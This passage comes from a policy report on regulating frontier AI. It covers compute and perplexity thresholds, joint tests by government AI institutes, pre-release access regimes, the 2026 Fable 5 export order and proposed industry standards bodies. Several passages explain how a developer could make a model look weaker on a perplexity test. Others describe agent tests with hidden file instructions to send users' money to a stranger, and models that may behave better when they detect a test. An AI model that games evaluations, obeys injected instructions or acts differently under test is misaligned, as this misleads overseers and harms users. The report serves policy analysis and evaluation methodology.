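Distillation creates another gap. A developer could train a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and use its answers to train a small one with 10^25. The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability, but its own training compute is far below the American threshold. The definition in SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, and New York deleted its provision on it.

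Better training methods also change which models a fixed computing threshold covers. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that required 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need 1.25 × 10^25 by October 2026. That is still above the European threshold but only an eighth of the American one. Over time, the thresholds also cover too many models, because companies keep spending more on ordinary models, and a model that was exceptional in 2023 becomes routine.

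Caputo's essay supports its argument with reports that pretraining was running out of data, though other researchers disputed those reports at the time. The argument doesn't depend on them, because even if larger training runs keep producing better models, a regulator can't tell from a single compute total how much of a model's ability came from other sources.

Legislators can update a threshold, but doing so is harder when several states share it. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to Maldonado. If California alone moved to 10^27, New York and Illinois would have to follow or lose the common definition. The easiest course for each state is to wait for the others, and meanwhile the current threshold remains the obvious choice even as it becomes a worse measure.

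### A band, or a different yardstick

In July 2026, the Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation, proposed getting around this with an international reference band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations, combined with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. According to GCSP, governments would review the band as algorithms improved and use it only for four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control.

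Adding a capability condition addresses part of the problem, but a compute range is less precise than a single number. Korea could treat a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations as covered while another government treats it as exempt, and both could claim to be applying the same standard. The capability condition would also cover the first model that could help design a pathogen, because that model would be well beyond the previous state of the art, but it might not cover a rival's equally dangerous model six months later.

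Maldonado would replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the American centre for AI standards would write and regularly update. This definition would be closer to what regulators care about, but they would first have to agree on tests. Compute thresholds appealed to legislators because they could set one without that agreement.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something between the two, a single number called perplexity that describes how well a model performs instead of what went into it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. To calculate it, an evaluator gives the model a passage and records the probability the model gave to each word that came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric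 mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing at random among four words each time.

A perplexity threshold would handle improved training methods better than a compute threshold does. If a company found a way to get the same predictions with an eighth of the computation, its compute total would fall but its model's perplexity wouldn't change. Perplexity is also a precise measure if everyone uses the same passages and unit of text.

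Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The first problem also applies to pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan expects a limit on perplexity would push companies further towards such training.

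A developer could easily make its model look less capable on a perplexity test by averaging each of the model's predictions with a guess spread evenly over 100,000 words. This halves nearly every probability that affects the score, so a perplexity of 4 becomes about 8. The model's ranking of possible next words stays the same, so anyone who always takes its first choice gets the same answers as before. A regulator could prevent this by examining the model before the developer altered its outputs. The American state laws mostly provide published reports, and such an examination requires much closer access.

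## Joint tests by government AI institutes

A law that defined frontier models by what they can do would need tests that give the same result in every country. Since 2024, government AI institutes have run three joint exercises to see how close they are to having such tests. In all three, the results depended heavily on the evaluators' choices, such as how they worded the prompts and who marked the answers.

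### A network of ten members

NAAIMES, the network behind these exercises, brings together institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. NIST announced at the time that the members had agreed on a joint statement about assessing the risks of advanced systems. A week later, in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) asked whether concerns about the American institute's future could hamper the cooperation.

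The network changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego hosted by CAISI, as the American centre was then called. The new name mentions measurement, evaluation and science, but not safety. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the UK AI Security Institute committed to leading the work of turning members' discussions into more detailed guidance.

### One model, three scores

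In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams spent October and November 2024 testing Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They knew that the tests were too easy to reveal anything new about the model, and wanted to find out whether they would get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

| Team | School maths | Reading | How the team set up the reading test |
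|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

For the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to the software that extracted the final number from each answer. Correcting these problems cut the model's error rate in Singapore's test from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the set-up had caused more than 60% of the apparent mistakes.

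The reading test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The Americans spent extra time refining theirs, and the model scored 9.4 points higher in their test than in the British one. Debugging could not remove this gap, because neither team had made a mistake. If the test had measured hacking skill and a release rule had set the limit at 80, the United States would have blocked a model that Britain and Singapore allowed.

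### Ten languages and an automatic judge

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes took about 700 English prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and translated all or some of them into nine other languages. Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Each institute then marked the answers in languages its staff knew, such as Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu for Canada and Kiswahili for Kenya.

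On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Overall scores in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 points of English, but the gaps were larger on some tests. Japan's institute found that attempts to get a forbidden instruction past one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English.

Because marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, the institutes also had a third language model judge them. Its ratings differed from the human markers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable. The judge model flagged 41 of these, missed 40, and rejected no answer that people had accepted. A regulator who relied on it alone would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. Across the languages,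 its most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

Human markers didn't always agree with each other either. One model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection. The English marker thought the answer was too vague to help a criminal, while the French marker thought it was detailed enough. The Cantonese marker, who worked in Canada, pointed out that a request for the full text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is harmless there because the Canadian copyright has expired. Markers could also see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have made them agree with the judge more often.

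Britain ran separate hacking tests on Mistral Large, with American and Singaporean help. This time the teams agreed on their prompts beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than it had been in November.

### Agents with tools

By July 2025, the institutes had moved on to testing AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant, although the British-led half of the exercise used an American version of a hacking test.

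Singapore led the other half, on fraud and leaks of private information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which they attempted using simulated tools. Some tasks openly asked for something criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the crime, or did the innocent task without causing harm. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%.

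Two other models served as judges. One disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, again depending on the language. In some cases, an agent started a criminal task, then stopped to ask a question. The human markers failed it for starting, while some model judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

A higher pass rate did not always mean that a model was safer, so two regulators could agree on a score and still disagree about whether it was a good sign. In tests for leaks of private information, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

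### How two competent teams get different scores

If institutes in London and Tokyo both test a new model on the same hacking tasks, they may still not be testing quite the same thing. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance for evaluators, warns that companies offering access to the same model may run it differently. One might use a compressed copy or limit how much text the model can take in at once. The safeguards may also have been switched off only for the London institute.

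Each team then writes its instructions and chooses its settings. In the British-led half of the 2025 exercise, teams from Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia measured the effect of several such choices. They ran two open models on 119 tasks in which an agent has to find hidden text, usually by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw. On the easier set of 79 tasks, extra reasoning instructions lowered one model's success rate from 67.5% to 62.0%. But a statistical analysis of the whole exercise found no significant effect from prompts, so testers in London and Tokyo couldn't assume that a prompt that helped one model would help another.

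Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a clearer effect. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier tasks fell by 39%, while the other's changed little. Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive model as Model E in their detailed results but as Model F in their key findings. Someone apparently swapped the labels, so a regulator who read only the key findings would have adjusted the wrong model.

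The teams also have to decide which tools the agent gets and how long it may work. When the researchers removed the tool for running Python code, both models usually found another way to run it. But on the easier tasks, one model then used about 13 times as many tokens (small pieces of text that models read and write), and the other about 120 times as many. If the Tokyo team offered fewer tools and set a tight token limit, the model could run out of tokens on tasks that it solved in London. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped these two models, but NAAIMES cites British work in which higher limits did raise success rates on cyber tasks.

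The British institute might spend a month improving its prompts and tools while the Japanese institute spends a day. Evaluators call this work capability elicitation, because it draws out abilities that a model has but doesn't show under default settings. A team that does more of it will usually get a higher score from the same model, so the score partly reflects the evaluator's effort. The score can also be too high if the team adjusts its prompts on the same questions it uses for the final test, because some of those adjustments will help only on those questions.

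Finally, the teams have to turn many attempts into one number. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt and makes ten attempts at each, the result depends on what counts as success:

| Scoring rule | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 20% |
| Solved at least once in ten attempts | 89% |
| Solved in more than half of the attempts | Under 1% |

This choice matters because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In the 2025 exercise, one model had such mixed results on 45 of the 79 easier tasks, and the other on 39.

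Teams can also disagree about which attempts to count. Seah and colleagues found signs of faulty software or missing files in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. If a model succeeds on 30 attempts out of 100 and 40% of its failures show such signs, a team in London could report a 30% success rate, while a team in Tokyo could leave out those 28 failures and report 42%.

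### The guidance of July 2026

NAAIMES published its first guidance document in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators and covers tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It recommends that evaluators who compare models mark all of them by the same criteria. They can vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out the most each model can do, but they should record what they changed and why. They should also keep full logs, run each question several times, report the uncertainty in the results, and check automatic judges against human markers.

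NAAIMES also recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% of the total to tune their prompts, and save the other 20–30% for the final score. This prevents the inflated scores described above, but leaves few questions to score. If a 100-question benchmark leaves 25 and a model gets about half of them right, the standard error is 10 points. Two institutes that set aside different questions could then easily get scores 10 or 15 points apart without either making a mistake. NAAIMES acknowledges that these percentages are a rule of thumb, and that the tuning set can be smaller when the benchmark is very large.

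Much of the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated testing that CAISI released for public comment earlier in 2026. NAAIMES takes its three design principles from that draft: making results comparable, testing under realistic conditions, and controlling costs. It also refers readers to the draft on choosing benchmarks, adjusting settings and writing code. NAAIMES's fuller advice on capability elicitation, including the three-way split, draws on British work, and it recommends a Singaporean guide to testing applications. NIST's draft therefore served as a focal point before it was final, though NIST may still change the text the others have built on.

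The guidance standardizes how evaluators report a test more than how they run it. It doesn't set a number of attempts, a token limit or a judge that everyone must use, so two institutes could follow it closely and still report different scores, as the American and British teams did on the reading test. But their records would show why the scores differed, which would have saved the 2024 teams some work.

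The guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. After the incidents of summer 2026, the lack of guidance on agents is the most serious of these gaps. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to give particular attention to agents next.

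Members also left several questions open. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to test first when money is short. NAAIMES doesn't know whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, or how to tell when a model has recognised a test but its written output doesn't mention it. If a model behaves better under test, institutes using identical methods will all get the same wrong result.

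### Methods without pass marks

The members have made real progress on methods in under two years, but none of it obliges a government to act on a result, so a minister can accept the work without giving up any decision about a company or a product. The 2025 summary of the language tests warned readers not to treat the scores as a sign that any system was fit for release. Reports on the second and third exercises hid which model got which score, and the 2026 guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

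A shared pass mark would be much harder to agree on. If ten governments decided that no developer may release a model that takes over a simulated company network in more than 20% of attempts, the American government might have to stop an American company from releasing a model because of that number. Governments would also have a reason to exploit small differences in method. The scoring table above shows how a government could move a model across the 20% line just by redefining success, so a pass mark would need much tighter rules than the current guidance.

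Shared methods also involve some conflict. CAISI (2026) wrote that the consensus in San Diego reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. So far the members have mostly avoided choosing between national products. The guidance names both Britain's testing software, Inspect, and Singapore's, Moonshot. Members have also divided the work by expertise, much as players in the disc experiments each took the nearest disc.

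### Did dropping "safety" keep the United States in?

The sequence of events suggests that it may have. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name earlier in 2025, and the United States was not listed as a participant in that July's exercise. In December the United States hosted a meeting, after which the network dropped the word too, and it has remained a member. The network's stated purpose also changed, from advancing AI safety in 2024 to building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI in the 2026 guidance, which fits better with an administration that wants AI to spread quickly.

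The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives another reason for the change: the new focus reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also had its own reason to be comfortable with the change, having renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The United States may also have stayed mainly because the network was adopting its methods. CAISI's statement supports this explanation, which would have been a good reason to stay under either name.

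The network also probably didn't drop much actual work. Its first exercise, under the old name, used school maths and openly aimed to improve testing methods rather than produce findings about safety. The second and third did test safeguards, fraud and hacking, but again mainly to improve the tests. None of the three tried to settle what level of risk is acceptable. The members came closest to that subject in their 2024 statement on risk assessment, and the 2026 guidance doesn't take it further.

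The new name probably made American membership easier to defend in Washington, but the evidence is circumstantial. An account of who proposed the change, and whether the United States had threatened to leave, would settle more. If the name was a concession to keep the United States in, it was a small one, because a testing network without the country where most frontier developers are based would have been far less useful. The name may cause problems later if members want to discuss when a bad result should delay a release and the American delegation replies that the network is only about measurement.

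### What it would take to accept another country's result

If Japan accepted British test results under mutual recognition, developers would face fewer repeated tests, and small institutes could rely on large ones. The exercises suggest that Japan would need several things first.

A government relying on a British test would need to know that Britain had tested the same model. A result for one version with its safeguards on is weak evidence about a later version with them off. The test report would have to identify the version, its settings and its tools, and expire when the developer substantially changed the model. Arrangements for access to unreleased models would also have to let Britain share what it found.

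Japan would also need evidence that British and Japanese teams usually get similar results. Every few months, the institutes could test the same model without seeing each other's scores, then publish the differences. Bank supervisors checked banks' risk models in a similar way. If the institutes' scores typically differed by 5 points, Japan could accept a British score that was 20 points from a limit but repeat the test if the score was 3 points away.

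Japan would need the logs to check an individual result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving enough information for others to understand and trust a result. Canada's institute also wants evaluators to withhold sensitive details, such as questions about biological weapons, which could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. Governments could publish a summary and share the full logs only with one another, but they would need to trust each other's security.

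Some tests would still have to be local, like the bridging studies that drug regulators ask for. A British test in English couldn't establish that a model's safeguards work in Japan, as the 2025 results in Japanese show. What counts as harmful can also depend on national law, as in the example of *The Waste Land*.

Countries would find it easier to accept each other's findings of danger than reassuring ones. If British testers show that a model can break into a well-defended network, Japanese experts can study the log or repeat the attack. If the British testers find nothing, the Japanese experts have to ask how many attempts they made, which tools they provided and how long they spent on their prompts. Mutual recognition could therefore begin with findings of danger, but developers would gain little from that because they most want other countries to accept the reassuring results.

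## Arrangements for testing models before release

Japan can't accept a British test result for an unreleased model unless British testers have had access to it. In Britain and the United States, the developer decides whether to give testers access. These voluntary arrangements came under strain in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off a new model for every customer three days after its launch.

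### What Washington asks for

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute test their major new models before and after release. In the spring of 2026 the institute, then still CAISI, renegotiated both agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can look for risks that the safeguards would hide. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

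The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A regulator in Seoul who wanted to match American practice would therefore have had little public information to work from.

The executive order of 2 June added a second route, which the security agencies run. Besides the access period of up to 30 days, the order lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model", and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. Only cyber capability counts towards the designation, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

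An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the president to warn that the measure would slow innovation, which surprised White House staff who thought Sacks supported it.

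The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary version could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Being chosen is valuable because a bank with early access, for example, can use the model to find holes in its own software before attackers have a similar one. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the officials who choose partners could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration.

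### Who can hold a model back

| | Before launch | Who can hold a model back | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US** | Voluntary tests by the institute, plus up to 30 days' access for models with advanced cyber capabilities | The developer, or the Commerce Department if it uses export controls | National security |
| **UK** | Voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute | The developer | Its own judgement |
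| **EU** | The developer tests the model and reduces its risks | The developer, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Systemic risk, or a breach of the AI Act |
| **China** | Security assessment and filing | The Cyberspace Administration | Forbidden content and other security failings |

The European duties begin before launch, but no official has to approve the result. The AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce any systemic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a scale that could affect the whole European market. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code also promise not to release a model until they have judged its risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves. The Commission can punish a company for skipping this work, but the company decides when the work is finished.

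Only China has a compulsory step before launch. Under requirements that the standards committee TC260 published in 2024, a company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These pass marks are more precise than anything in the Western arrangements, but the tests mostly measure what a model says, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

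### Claude Mythos, April to July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, though no law required it to. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic gave it to only about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, the company announced that it was extending access to about 200.

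A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and released Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

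Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. Ghaffary and Eastland explain in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department used its power over exports to require permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Mythos Preview, which the order didn't name, stayed available.

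The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. When the company repeated the work, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, though it also says that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the company is right, the government restricted Fable 5 over something anyone could have done with a rival's model.

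On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests for help with code more often. It had also promised government testers expanded early access to its strongest models, plus staff and computing power.

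The new filter didn't fit the purpose of export controls, which restrict who receives something, because it changed what the model would do for any user, American or foreign. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the episode raised doubts about whether export controls can lawfully be used to regulate access to AI.

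Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, the executive order had stated that it did not authorise mandatory preclearance. The approval and the disclaimer are legally compatible, because the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models and does not affect other laws. At the government's request, and without an order, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of administration-approved customers.

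Another government following the American example could copy either the published arrangement, in which developers volunteer for a review of up to 30 days, or the practice of stopping a model after launch by private letter, without specific reasons. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear technical grounds. It thought the standard behind the June order would halt nearly all new releases if applied to every company.

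### Access that another government can withdraw

Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reports that Indian companies got early access to Anthropic's strongest models through Glasswing and lost it within days. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international partners. No one in the Indian government could help a Mumbai bank that had planned to use the model to repair its software.

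Foreign testers were in much the same position. British testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch, but Anthropic's description of the order includes no exception for foreign government staff. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was over, which would have had a similar effect. An institute outside the United States needs the developer's consent to test a model before release and, in practice, the US government's as well.

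A legal right to access only partly solves this. If the Commission demanded access to a model that the US government had closed to foreigners, the developer would have to break US or EU rules, or leave the European market. The Commission could fine the developer, but it couldn't make the US government lift the restriction.

Australia has decided to legislate after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan that ministers announced on 10 November. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has yet to say which models the law would cover or when it would start. As in other small markets, the law's effect will depend largely on whether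 developers would rather comply or launch late.

The June order also had an effect at home that the government can hardly have wanted. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that American rules would spread abroad as European ones do, but this restriction spread from foreigners to Americans, because the company had only a few hours' notice and couldn't tell the two apart. Two weeks later it could, at least for a short list of organisations. A government that wants to keep a model at home therefore needs only a little preparation, which is a problem for regulators elsewhere.

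### Standards bodies from the industry

The events of June left AI companies wanting predictable rules. In response, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it needs and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability because other models could do the same work. A published scale would at least have given the two sides specific criteria to debate.

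On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body similar to FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokerage firms fund FINRA, a private organisation that polices them under the supervision of the SEC, the securities regulator. Hassabis's body would test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

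Hassabis's plan also has a 30-day period, but accounts of it differ. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would share models up to 30 days before release, while Fortune (2026) reports at least 30 days. Neither quite matches the period in the executive order. Thirty days is becoming a focal point, but there is no agreement yet on what the period measures. Fortune adds that testing would be voluntary until the evaluations proved effective, and could then become compulsory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States.

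Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both wanted regulation but looked to different agencies as examples. Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft design before airlines can use it. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but doesn't license reactors. The two approaches differ on who gives final approval for a launch.

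For a while the White House seemed likely to adopt Hassabis's version. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal within three days. The plan then stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

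OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

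At the end of September the body was still a plan, though some coverage made it sound nearly ready. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies were already approaching Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to run it. According to 李, Krishnan was one of several people under discussion, and the working group had not yet contacted some of the others. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

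The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out what the companies' earlier promises require in practice. Its planners disagree about whether it should test models itself. Some think CAISSI lacks the resources to keep up, while others may see little point in duplicating its work. The planners don't expect Meta or most developers of open models to be in the first round, which leaves out some of the models that are hardest to recall after release.

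FINRA is a weak guide to how such a body would behave. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a business. A developer that left the new authority would lose some reputation and perhaps a few cautious customers. The White House accord of September doesn't create comparable pressure. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* lists a board committee to oversee the controls and audits, but nothing in the accord requires a developer to wait for the auditor's opinion before launching a model.

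### The antitrust objection

Competitors that agree to restrict what they sell risk violating American antitrust law. If three leading developers agree to wait 30 days before a launch, customers get new products later and each company has less reason to hurry. Agreeing on a shared method for measuring models' hacking skill carries much less legal risk, since each company can still launch when it likes.

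In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or making it harder for newcomers to compete. 李 reports a similar worry that the planned authority's standards could shut out open-model developers who had no part in writing those standards.

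The objection soon reached the courts. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit by chatbot subscribers, who argued that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement simply by supporting a slowdown in public. Altman held that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. That seems right for shared tests, but it is a much riskier assumption for a shared delay.

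Government supervision offers a better defense against antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* that antitrust law didn't reach stockbrokers' fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. A standards body under federal oversight, which is what the companies first wanted, might get similar protection if Congress gave its supervisor comparable powers. Going ahead without that oversight has made the companies' body easier to start but also easier to sue. A full exemption may not be necessary. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

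### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by statute, but none of the three main proposals has passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block a dangerous model, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would change the least about what happens before a launch, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Trahan's revised version adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, as it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give the United States a compulsory step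 before launch, as China has, though for very different reasons.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, by which time developers may have replaced their current models several times.

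Regulators abroad would value any of these mainly for giving them a rule they can read. The 30-day period rests on an executive order, which a president could revoke, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on the first day of his new term. A statute would be harder to repeal and would have to state when the government can block a model. Without waiting for Congress, California politicians proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies in November.

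### Why tests have spread faster than release conditions

Shared tests do not delay releases, but delays are expensive. A developer that expects to earn $20 million a day from a new model gives up $600 million by waiting 30 days, unless it can use the time for work it had to do anyway.

The people who meet through NAAIMES also lack the authority to agree on release conditions. Evaluators from ten governments can compare methods over several days in Seoul and then use them at home. Release decisions belong to a commerce secretary, an intelligence chief, the European Commission and China's internet regulator, who have no comparable network and answer to different laws. They also stop models for different reasons. If Washington held a model for 30 days to study its hacking ability and Beijing held it for 30 days to study its political answers, the two reviews would have little in common beyond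 their length.

A common access period would cost developers almost nothing extra if one large country introduced a waiting period first. If the United States held every covered model for a fixed 30 days, British, Korean and European testers could examine it during the same 30 days without adding any delay. This works only if the United States gives foreign testers access while its own are still working. If each country has to wait for the previous one to finish, three 30-day reviews delay a release by 90 days, and developers will have good reason to oppose the second and third.

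## Declarations and US-China talks after the incidents of 2026

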